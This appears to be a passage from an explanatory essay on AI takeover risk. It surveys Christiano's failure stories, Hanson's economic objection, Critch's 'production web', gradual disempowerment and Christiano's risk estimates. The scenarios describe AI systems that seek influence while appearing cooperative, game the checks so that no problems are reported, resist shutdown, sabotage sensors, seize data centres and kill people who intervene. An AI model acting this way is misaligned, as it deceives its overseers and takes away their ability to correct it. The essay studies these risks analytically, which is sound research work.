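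Christiano said he didn't know how often training would find such policies. He was worried because many different goals make influence useful, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance was that training modifies policies gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal while it was still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if its understanding of the goal remained imperfect, later training could raise its score just as well by making it slightly more influence-seeking as by improving its understanding of the goal. Christiano concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

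Christiano reasons about which policies training *could* favour and reports no experiments. His most secure point is that if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative, seeming cooperative becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system too. A careless test can make matters worse by giving such a system a standard to game.

Christiano called efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only if the overseer knows or understands something the influence-seeker does not. Once AI systems can outthink people, the overseers have to be AI systems too, and training may give them the same tendency to seek influence. Barnett's monitors, each slightly weaker than the system it watches, are an immune system. Continuous progress keeps the gap in ability between monitor and system small, but a monitor that is itself seeking influence may have no reason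 to report what it sees.

### Why the end could be sudden

At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful. They might run profitable services or give sensible policy advice so that more people consulted them. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with its investors' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to defend itself when people tried to shut it down.

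Christiano thought people would generally understand the danger but struggle to judge its size, and that precautions might be expensive. People might therefore do little until a clear warning shot. But if they are good at stopping small failures, he added, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". This is a problem for the argument in Barnett's essay, which relies on small failures leading to fixes that work on stronger systems. The absence of larger failures is good news if the fixes remove the underlying motive, but it hides the danger if they only teach systems which behaviour gets them shut down.

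Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. This would change the incentives of influence-seeking systems, which could then gain more from a catastrophe than from continued cooperation.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this change could be abrupt. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 10, a successful seizure of power at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If an attempt has a 9% chance of success, it is worth 9 on average, so the system cooperates. At 11%, an attempt is worth 11, so the system tries to seize power. Its ability and society's dependence may both have grown smoothly, and the system would have cooperated in a test at 9%.

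Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. A few automated systems would fail in response to a local shock. Their failures would enlarge the shock and push other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, where they would fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes. A society can recover from an ordinary cascade of accidents, but this one would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people could probably not remove.

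He also described a quieter version, in which armies and bureaucracies automate and their nominal leaders come to depend on automated systems they don't understand. Military leaders might give an order and find that it has no effect. Their attempt to respond would have to go through the same systems. In either version the final loss of control is abrupt, even though AI capability grew gradually.

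Coordination between AI systems is the least developed part of Christiano's account. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup at the same moment, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another reader, replied that China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves, did not require especially strong coordination. Ngo thought such coordination would be difficult for AI systems as powerful as present-day companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

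Ngo later reread the essay, found this part vague and became less confident in the scenario. Christiano does not specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a correlated failure to be irrecoverable, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one by one. His essay shows that gradual progress is compatible with a sudden loss of control. But he does not estimate how similar the systems would be, how they would be connected or what each would gain by acting, which we would need to know to judge how likely such a loss is. He and others wrote more detailed stories in 2021.

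### Speed as an aggravating factor

Christiano wrote that both kinds of failure are worse when progress is fast and that a fast takeoff can be a key risk factor, but added, "I’m scared even if we have several years." If takeoff were fast enough, he expected events to look more like the stock image of AI catastrophe, because society would have less time to adopt AI before the crisis. He thought the underlying problems would be much the same but would play out inside one AI laboratory.

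Wei Dai offered several scenarios that he thought the essay had left out or obscured. In one, a country lets a single AI system run its whole economy and the system eventually turns on people. In another, abundant spare computing power allows a sudden takeover when researchers find the last missing piece of general AI. Christiano replied that these factors would compound the risks he had described. He thought it important to understand failure in a more "business as usual" scenario, so that people could separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as fast takeoff, war and inattention.

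This distinction explains why evidence against a sudden jump did not reassure Christiano much. Such evidence rules out one thing that would make the risk worse. To rule out the risk itself, a critic would have to show that training will not produce systems with the wrong aims, or that people will still be able to correct them. Hanson tried to show something close to this.

### Hanson's objection from economics

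When one party hires another to act for them, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. A principal who cannot see everything the agent knows and does may get less than they wanted, which is an agency failure. The agent may also earn more than was needed to hire them, and the excess is an agency rent. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) argued that Christiano was predicting agency failure on a scale that the large literature on the subject did not support.

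Hanson thought losses from agency failure probably grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If an agent produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 10, a more capable agent might produce 200 and the principal might lose 20, keeping 180 instead of 90. Hanson read Christiano as fearing that losses would grow so much faster than gains that people would end up far worse off than if they had never used the agents.

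Hanson wrote that the literature on agency relations had identified many things that make them harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, unusual agents and agents who can easily coordinate. It had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. Hanson argued that anyone who thought AI would be radically different needed to make the case, and that even an unusually severe problem might be better left until people knew the details.

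Christiano answered in a comment on the post that standard models assume the principal is perfectly rational too. If the principal is less able than the agent, the effect should be similar to the agent having information the principal lacks, and economists agree that such an imbalance creates agency costs. In his version of the royal example, the child is worse off when the *neighbouring* king acquires much smarter advisers, because competition then forces the child to let their own advisers make more and more decisions on matters too complicated for the child to understand.

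Christiano added that property rights are not perfectly secure, so people who own most of the wealth on paper might not keep it. Hanson had mentioned a well-known concern that AI systems would save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, but he had treated this as separate from Christiano's scenario. Christiano said the two outcomes were not very different.

Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that only certain kinds of hidden information, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, cause agency failures, and that he saw no reason why smarter agents should have much more of that information. He also said that models with less rational principals and perfectly rational agents existed and did not show huge rents. When a reader asked for references, Hanson linked some papers, but the reader found in them only models in which the agent was the less rational party or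 both had the same limits.

Courts and police normally limit what an agent can take. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that people could not count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. He used deposed child monarchs to show that agents do overthrow their principals. But a commenter on his post pointed out that advisers have deposed adult emperors too. If advisers deposed children no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that the gap in ability between agent and principal makes little difference. A list of deposed children cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out those who kept their thrones.

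### What the principal-agent literature can show

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 after consulting Hanson, Christiano and several economists. They concluded that the literature neither conflicts with Christiano's scenario nor provides much support for it.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he was predicting extremely high agency rents, and he said he was not. AI agents might earn rents of an ordinary size. The main loss would come later, when the accumulated rents gave AI systems more influence over the future than people had. Carlier and Davidson illustrated the difference with an agent who uses their earnings to buy a gun and then shoots the principal. Economists would not count the principal's great loss as an agency rent.

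Ordinary rents can build up in this way while people grow richer. Suppose all wealth earns 20% a year and everyone reinvests all their earnings. AI systems manage people's wealth and keep a tenth of the return, so people's wealth grows at 18% a year while the AI systems' own wealth grows at the full 20%. After *t* years, people hold (1.18/1.20)^*t* of the total. Their share falls to about half after 41 years, though they are then nearly 900 times as rich as at the start. The agency losses are as modest and proportional as Hanson expected, yet they halve people's relative economic influence.

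The calculation assumes that AI systems can keep and invest what they take. Their owners might collect it instead. Hanson compared this to slavery, in which owners collected most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Competition could also reduce the rents, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker. Carlier and Davidson therefore regarded the size of the rents as a crucial open question. They first wrote that agents *will* earn some rents when their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect, but changed this to *could* after Wei Dai pointed to a standard model with no rents.

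Carlier and Davidson had other reasons to doubt that the existing models could settle much. They searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Results also depended heavily on the details of each model, so they did not carry over easily to new situations. Most models assumed enforceable contracts, which Carlier and Davidson considered reasonable for AI systems about as intelligent as people, or where powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They also thought people would stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement. A reader questioned this last claim, which again relies on people noticing the problem and acting in time.

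Hanson objected to their summary of his position. He had not claimed that the literature was strong evidence against high rents, only that those who expected AI to be radically different had to argue for that view. He also thought it too easy to dismiss economic models because their assumptions might be wrong, since critics can say the same of any theory. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it regularly caused disasters that the standard models missed.

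That is a fair defence of the literature as a guide to ordinary delegation. Hanson shows that a more intelligent agent does not, by itself, imply a disaster for the principal. Christiano replied that disaster could still come through competition and a declining share of influence, but he did not model how far the decline would go. Neither argument bears much on a correlated failure, where the danger is what the agents do together once nobody can enforce the contract.

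Researchers still apply principal-agent theory to nearer-term problems. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies it, along with the common law of agency, to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. For the more extreme scenarios, Carlier and Davidson suggested looking at military security, where guards have killed the kings and national leaders they were protecting. They thought researchers could study such cases to learn what made betrayal more likely and how rulers had protected themselves against it.

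## Failure stories with competent institutions and many competing AI systems

In Christiano's next story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), people catch and correct one failure after another for years but still lose control. This addresses a possible objection to his 2019 account, that a more alert society would notice what was going wrong and correct it.

Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He wrote that in it alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. Because institutions respond well for most of the story, it is a useful test of the argument that gradual progress makes AI risk manageable.

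The word "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that systems learn to pursue what their training rewarded, rather than some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. The systems in this story therefore keep trying to produce results that people will judge to be good. Christiano considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story. He made it partly to examine what goes wrong when the reward itself is only a proxy.

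### A society that corrects its mistakes

The story opens with a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, help design the next factories, and direct investment into them. Solar farms and chip plants go up very quickly. People still understand most of what is happening. American defence officials fear that falling even a few years behind China would make the United States irrelevant, so they prioritise keeping the boom going.

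Then the details become too complicated for people to follow. Engineers can't say why one robot design is better than another, and investors can't assess arguments about where the economy will be in six months. So people judge the systems by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that American cities survive elaborate war games and that their own investment accounts keep growing.

Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue to support it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city still look good.

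These are the small, recoverable failures that Barnett's argument relies on, and people respond as he hoped. When they discover a fraud, developers penalise it heavily in training, and the systems learn to avoid anything that someone will later recognise as fraud. People use satellites to check the reports they receive through the city's own communications. An adviser that used to aim for a high current balance now aims for a high balance that will still look honest next year. It can achieve this by being honest or by making sure that nobody ever discovers its fraud, although the latter is difficult for now.

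People keep strengthening the checks by auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives do little except decide what to delegate, and AI assistants write their talking points. Many people are frightened. Christiano compares their position to riding a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and gets noticeably faster every month. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power.

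Drones then create a harder problem when they become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traceable to a legal owner, so every city needs automated defences. Before the situation becomes truly terrifying, governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable. Someone is now held responsible for any harm a drone does, and AI systems everywhere learn to avoid causing it. States also sign treaties against the worst offences. People can't understand how the rules or treaties work, but they can see that nobody is dying.

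By this time people can't understand the monitoring either. Machines build the sensors and maintain the rules that stop anyone from assembling a private army. Earlier, AI watchdogs could explain why a particular development was dangerous, and people acted on the warnings. Now people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Some auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell whether it makes consumer goods or weapons.

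The systems would foresee and prevent any catastrophe that cameras would record, so the remaining failure is one that no report would show. Machines destroy the sensors or insert flaws into them, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with pictures of ideal news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Experts in the story are not surprised, and they can't point to one event that people should have prevented. People can use their existing sensors to design new ones, but only by optimising something they can already measure. Real improvement requires anticipating a kind of trouble that no sensor yet records, and by the end humans think far too slowly to do that.

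Most of the argument that the risk is manageable holds in this story. Failures appear while they are small, and people fix them in time. But the fixes don't work on much stronger systems. Each fix rewards systems when no problems are reported, and a strong enough system can make sure none are reported even when people aren't safe.

### Speed and the other assumptions

Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind of weird" world to explosive, AI-driven progress would take 3 to 30 years, depending largely on where one starts counting, and he set the story near the 3-year end. He thought it would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a much slower one, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. This partly supports those who find gradual progress reassuring, but the reassurance comes from having more time, and a continuous takeoff can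 still last only three years.

One reader asked why a security system would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, some system would show it to them, so the takeover has to involve steps that don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. He expected events to become that hard to follow eventually, but thought that by then AI would more likely have helped people solve alignment or reorganise the world.

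Christiano thought the AI systems would compete constantly, as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King might. But many of them would do well by their own standards if people were deluded about the world, so those systems would each tend to help delude people. He had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly. The shared incentive partly answers Ngo's doubt that rival systems would act together, though only if most of them learn similar goals.

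Changing the assumption about training usually makes failure come sooner. Influence-seeking systems, like those in the 2019 account, would only have to stop people from taking back the resources the systems controlled, rather than corrupt every sensor. Christiano thought there were more technical ways to avoid this problem, but that extra sensors would help much less.

He also doubted that society would be so competent and unified. He thought a likely alternative was a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere while people shouted at each other and the processes for correcting the situation broke down.

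### Competition between firms

Shortly before Christiano's story appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors, none of them dominant. Critch focused on competition between the organisations that use AI systems, whereas Christiano focused on what each system was trying to do.

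In Critch's main story, several companies sell software that analyses a firm's finances and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous severance pay. Together the firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

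The web is hard to challenge in court because it sells people goods at very low prices and antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard. Even the firms' own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives threaten human survival, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

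Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their work before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries offer looser rules, attract the firms and prosper, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance.

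He called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course because faster producers displace slower ones, whoever they are.

Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one company's systems would not be enough, since another company could take its place. He wanted firms and states to find ways to cooperate that reduce the pressure to compete, alongside work on the preferences of individual systems. He thought such processes could arise at any speed of takeoff. One version of the production web ends within about two years. He also described a "flash war", in which two countries programme their warning systems to retaliate automatically and one malfunctions.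 He granted that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

A reader who admired the post objected in a later review that nearly all its scenarios assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption supports this objection. Such friction would give people more time, but it would not stop the process if firms that automated still outcompeted the others in the end.

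### Whether aligning each system would be enough

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the AI systems in Critch's stories were not aligned with their owners. Christiano agreed. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in a firm had that goal. An aligned firm would automate and compete like other firms, but it would still pass its gains on to shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. An aligned automated chief executive would also explain to the board what was happening.

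Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. At first the automated chief executive consults the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. But this slows the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them, even if it warns that they will like the results less. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none succeeds in getting them to stop.

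With some invented payoffs, the problem looks like this:

| | Company B keeps the meetings | Company B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the meetings** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A drops them** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each company gains 1 by dropping its meetings, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Honest advice about the payoffs does not change this, but an agreement that both companies could enforce would, and aligned advisers might help them write one.

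Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting ever further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment, so the dispute was partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The comparison works if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he did not consider a system that knowingly causes its owners' deaths a borderline case.

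Critch also asked what exactly was misaligned in Christiano's own story, and Christiano answered "every single machine." The financial adviser knew its client would object if they discovered the Ponzi scheme. The watchdogs frightened or comforted people depending on what those people had asked for, whereas an aligned system would have explained the danger as well as it could. The machines that built the sensors deliberately left weaknesses in them. No machine was trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. Christiano therefore thought better motives in the individual systems would prevent the outcome. He believed intent alignment would also prevent Critch's production web, though not every other catastrophe AI might cause.

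The two also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive world. Christiano thought the cost was very small. He imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% of income and someone with other priorities saves 95%. He estimated that the second person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where growth is proportional to the savings rate, that person's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share would fall by only 31%.

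Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but worried about an earlier period, when ruthless business practices might give one country an advantage and its rivals might copy them. Christiano asked why these practices would win. Critch suggested that organisations devoted to production would cooperate especially well with each other. Christiano could not see why, for example, American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones when firms that sold their knowledge would do better. They did not reach agreement.

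Carl Shulman argued that governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced roughly two fifths of the world's output and held an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. These powers have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about the coming extermination of humanity, leaders would learn that an unregulated race would kill them too, and the governments involved would be few enough to strike a bargain. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably would not.

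Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity became extinct this century. Another commenter suggested that well-intentioned but incompetent military AI systems might cause a war by sincerely persuading leaders that automatic threats were safe. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over irreversible decisions to systems that were so bad at forecasting the result.

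Christiano seems to be right about the production web as Critch first described it. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training for productivity, so alignment has already failed. In another version, the systems do what their owners ask, but competition leads the owners to ask for things that ruin them all. Shulman's reply to that version depends on political leaders acting on good advice.

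### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed this second version in detail and called it "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI systems outcompete people and take over their roles, people lose much of their ability to keep these institutions serving them.

In the economy, workers who are no longer needed lose bargaining power, and AI systems take over the decisions that direct production. Culture changes as AI systems produce more of it and communicate more with each other. Ideas may then spread because AI systems pass them on, whether or not they are good for people. A state that depends on its citizens' work for revenue has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but one that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits has little incentive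 to represent them. AI also gives the state more influence over what citizens believe and do, which makes it harder for them to organise against the change.

These mechanisms can reinforce each other. People who have lost economic power would normally turn to politics, but their political influence is shrinking too. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a similar account of dependence on AI. Companies replace human managers with AI to avoid falling behind competitors, and then need still more AI to keep pace. Switching the systems off would do more and more harm, because people's livelihoods and national defence come to depend on them.

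*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider both relative and absolute disempowerment. People might grow richer while their share of influence falls, or they might become unable to command resources at all. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment would be global and permanent, and they think it could plausibly lead to extinction because human flourishing requires substantial resources. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

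The process might begin well before AI systems can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If the assistants lead these teams to produce work that reflects human values less well, but the teams still win because they are more efficient, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values while people are still nominally doing it. The study presents this link to gradual disempowerment as a possibility, not a measured trend.

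### AI advisers and human owners

Several critics of Kulveit and colleagues argued, much as Shulman did, that aligned AI advisers would warn people if they were losing control, and that people could then vote for something different. One critic expected people to keep explicit control of nearly all organisations, because giving it up would be so obviously disempowering. If a few organisations strayed from their purpose, the rest of society could restrain them through the courts.

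Defenders of the paper answered that good advice often fails to produce action. Climate scientists have given detailed warnings, backed by a broad consensus, yet governments have not coordinated an adequate response. Another reply gave the example of an honest, law-abiding AI adviser that tells its user only a massive reform of government would help, but declines to say how to bring that about because doing so would be illegal. One of the paper's authors, interviewed by Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, also thought governments would be unlikely to let citizens have AI systems that could organise an effective protest.

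Whether advisers would help enough depends partly on how leaders perceive the danger. Nuclear war would kill them at once, and they have taken great care to avoid it. Climate change harms different people at different times, so delay is easier. Shulman's argument assumes that leaders would treat a loss of control like nuclear war. That seems reasonable if extermination is approaching, but less convincing for a gradual loss of influence, because leaders would have no obvious deadline for acting and some of them may benefit from the process.

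Wiblin also objected in the interview that if people own all the AI systems, they receive the profits, so it is unclear in what sense they become economically disempowered. Everyone might hold shares in a fund covering the whole economy, or the state might tax AI companies and distribute the money. A defender of the paper doubted that a fund could easily cover such an economy. Both solutions also rely on the state to protect property or redistribute income after the state has lost much of its reason to care about most citizens.

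The author told Wiblin that competition would cause a race to the bottom even if each person's AI was perfectly aligned with them. He compared the resources needed to prevent this to those a body uses to fight cancer. A coordinated civilisation would have to keep policing competitors that would otherwise consume its surplus. His argument bears on Critch and Christiano's disagreement about whether protecting human values takes a lot of resources. Christiano's calculation suggests that an owner can sustain a modest competitive disadvantage for a long time, assuming others respect the owner's property.

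Some of the disagreement again comes from what people mean by alignment. One defender said that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment do not require misalignment if "aligned" means doing roughly what the developer wants and approves of. If alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, solving it would prevent the problem. The first meaning is closer to intent alignment.

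Competition may also cause alignment to fail later. Another defender imagined an aligned system that honestly tells its owner it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner under competitive pressure might accept that risk. If owners accepted it seven times, with the same independent risk each time, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48%.

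### When the loss becomes permanent

Handing decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control of their situation. It also raises the possibility of dealing with problems as they emerge, as Barnett had suggested. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity might keep control over the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. People might then be like airline passengers, who choose where to go but leave the flying to the pilot.

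The comparison fails if people can no longer change the destination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never have a realistic way to regain it. It rates present influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and considers the probability of permanent loss separately. A society at 0.2 might recover after a change of government, while one at 0.6 might be about to make its dependence on AI irreversible.

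These conditions clarify what would count as a point of no return, but they do not show where it lies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that assessing influence involves judgements about which kinds matter and whose interests count. A single score also omits how influence is divided among people. According to Wiblin's summary, the author he interviewed admitted that the research was still at a "beta" stage. Projects under way include an index to track how much agency people are losing. Until a measure like this works, it is hard to test the claim that a gradual decline will become permanent, or for a government to know how long it can safely wait.

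*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in two accounts of gradual disempowerment, points out that both assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But that loss of power might itself interrupt progress. Widespread unemployment or political unrest could reduce investment in AI, or lead voters to demand limits on it while they still had influence. The loss of power could also lead to the early breakdown of order that Christiano considered likely. A steady decline is therefore only one possible outcome for a society that handles AI badly.

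### What fails in each story

AI capability can grow continuously in all of these stories, although some of Critch's versions unfold very quickly. The stories differ in whether alignment fails, institutions fail or both do. Institutions are also limited in Christiano's 2021 story, because stopping alone would put any country at too great a disadvantage, but they deal well with every problem that people can see.

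| Story | What fails | How control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Both | Systems pursue proxies or influence, and people respond too little or too late |
| Christiano, 2021 | Mainly alignment | Systems learn to prevent reports of trouble, and people can no longer check them |
| Critch, production web | Both; alignment is the root cause for Christiano, and failed bargaining for Critch | Competition pushes firms to drop human oversight |
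| Critch, flash war | Mainly institutions | Countries rely on automatic threats, and a warning system malfunctions |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Institutions; intent alignment may succeed | Economies, cultures and states stop depending on people |

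## Whether risk estimates follow expected takeoff speed

The failure stories describe how people could lose control during a continuous takeoff, but they do not put a probability on it. A simple formula shows how much an estimate of the risk should depend on the kind of takeoff someone expects:

risk = the sum, over takeoff types, of P(type) × P(serious misalignment | type) × P(no correction | serious misalignment, type)

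The vertical bar means "given". P(type) reflects the claim about how capability grows. The probability of serious misalignment depends on how hard alignment is. The probability that nobody corrects it depends largely on institutions, although they also need a working method.

Take an invented case in which someone gives a discontinuous takeoff a one-third chance and thinks a continuous one would be safer in both respects:

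| Takeoff | Probability | Serious misalignment | No correction | Risk within this type | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous | 1/3 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Continuous | 2/3 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 10.7 points |

The total risk is 24%, and it falls to 16% if this person becomes certain that takeoff will be continuous. The total equals 16% plus 0.24 times the probability of a discontinuous takeoff, so it would be 28% for someone who thought the two types equally likely and about 18% for someone who gave a jump one chance in ten. Evidence against a jump therefore cannot lower the estimate below 16%. To reduce the remaining risk to 1% without making misalignment less likely, people would have to correct misalignment 97.5% of the time.

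A continuous takeoff is not necessarily safer. It gives people more time to test weaker systems and prepare, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an advantage of a fast takeoff. Whoever builds the first AI controls the whole process and, if careful, can do everything right without having to lobby anyone. In a slow takeoff, the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states. Someone who gave enough weight to the risks of that competition would become more worried on learning that takeoff will be continuous.

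The formula leaves out misuse, wars between countries, and disempowerment by AI systems that do what their owners want. It also treats correction as a single event, although people in a continuous takeoff would have to correct one generation of systems after another. The 24% also assumes that a takeoff happens, so someone who gave takeoff a 70% chance would multiply the 24% by 0.7 and get about 17%.

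### Christiano's estimates, 2021 to 2023

Christiano has given several estimates, and they measure different things. In December 2021 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him about existential risk. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure allows for the chance that people succeed. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if they failed as badly as possible.

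An expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the share of humanity's potential that failure would destroy, so it differs from a probability of catastrophe. An expected loss of 15% could mean a 17% chance of losing nine tenths of that potential, or a 30% chance of losing half of it.

In 2023, Christiano gave a narrower estimate on the *Bankless* podcast, putting the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. Al-Sibai quotes this range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, though the headline gives only the upper end.

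The same year, Paul Christiano published a longer list that distinguishes between takeover, death and other ways of ruining the future. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces the list. In it, "powerful AI" means AI capable of making human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| By AI systems that humans build | 15% |
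| Later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| AI takeover, as above | 22% |
| Deaths for other reasons, as above | 9% |
| Some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

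Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points. The other 24 come from dangers that the formula leaves out, none of which requires a misaligned AI system. Christiano had described one such danger to Filan, which is that people are still working out what they want from the future, and AI will change how they think and talk about it. If that process went wrong, people would by then be content with the result, and nobody outside would be there to tell them to try again.

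One reader of Young doubted that every bad future should count as irreversible. A thousand-year dictatorship sustained by AI would be terrible, but it might eventually end, or the dictator might change. The 46% therefore also depends on how long a disaster must last to count as permanent.

Christiano asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build was closely related to his work, and he advised people not to defer even to that. The move from "10% or 20%" in 2021 to 22% in 2023 therefore does not show that he had grown more worried, since the measures differ and the change is smaller than the day-to-day variation he described. The list is also more than three years old.

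In reply to a reader, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. He doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent situation, but taken at face value, the two numbers mean that he expected people to prevent about 70% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen. His 15% is low partly because he expected people to worry and act, so it doesn't support the view that worry and action are unnecessary.

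### What the totals leave open

Someone might still argue that Christiano feared only a sudden jump. He thought a fast takeoff had about a one-in-three chance in 2022, and the whole of his 15% could in principle come from there. Several divisions of the risk give the same total:

| Risk if takeoff is fast (1/3) | Risk if takeoff is slow (2/3) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 15% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% |
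| 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 0% | 22.5% | 15% |

The top row describes a person who thinks a slow takeoff is perfectly safe, and the bottom row a person who thinks only a slow takeoff is dangerous. Their headline estimates are identical. (The comparison also assumes that Christiano's view of takeoff did not change between 2022 and 2023, and his one third refers to takeoffs that fail his test of economic growth, some of which could still be continuous.)

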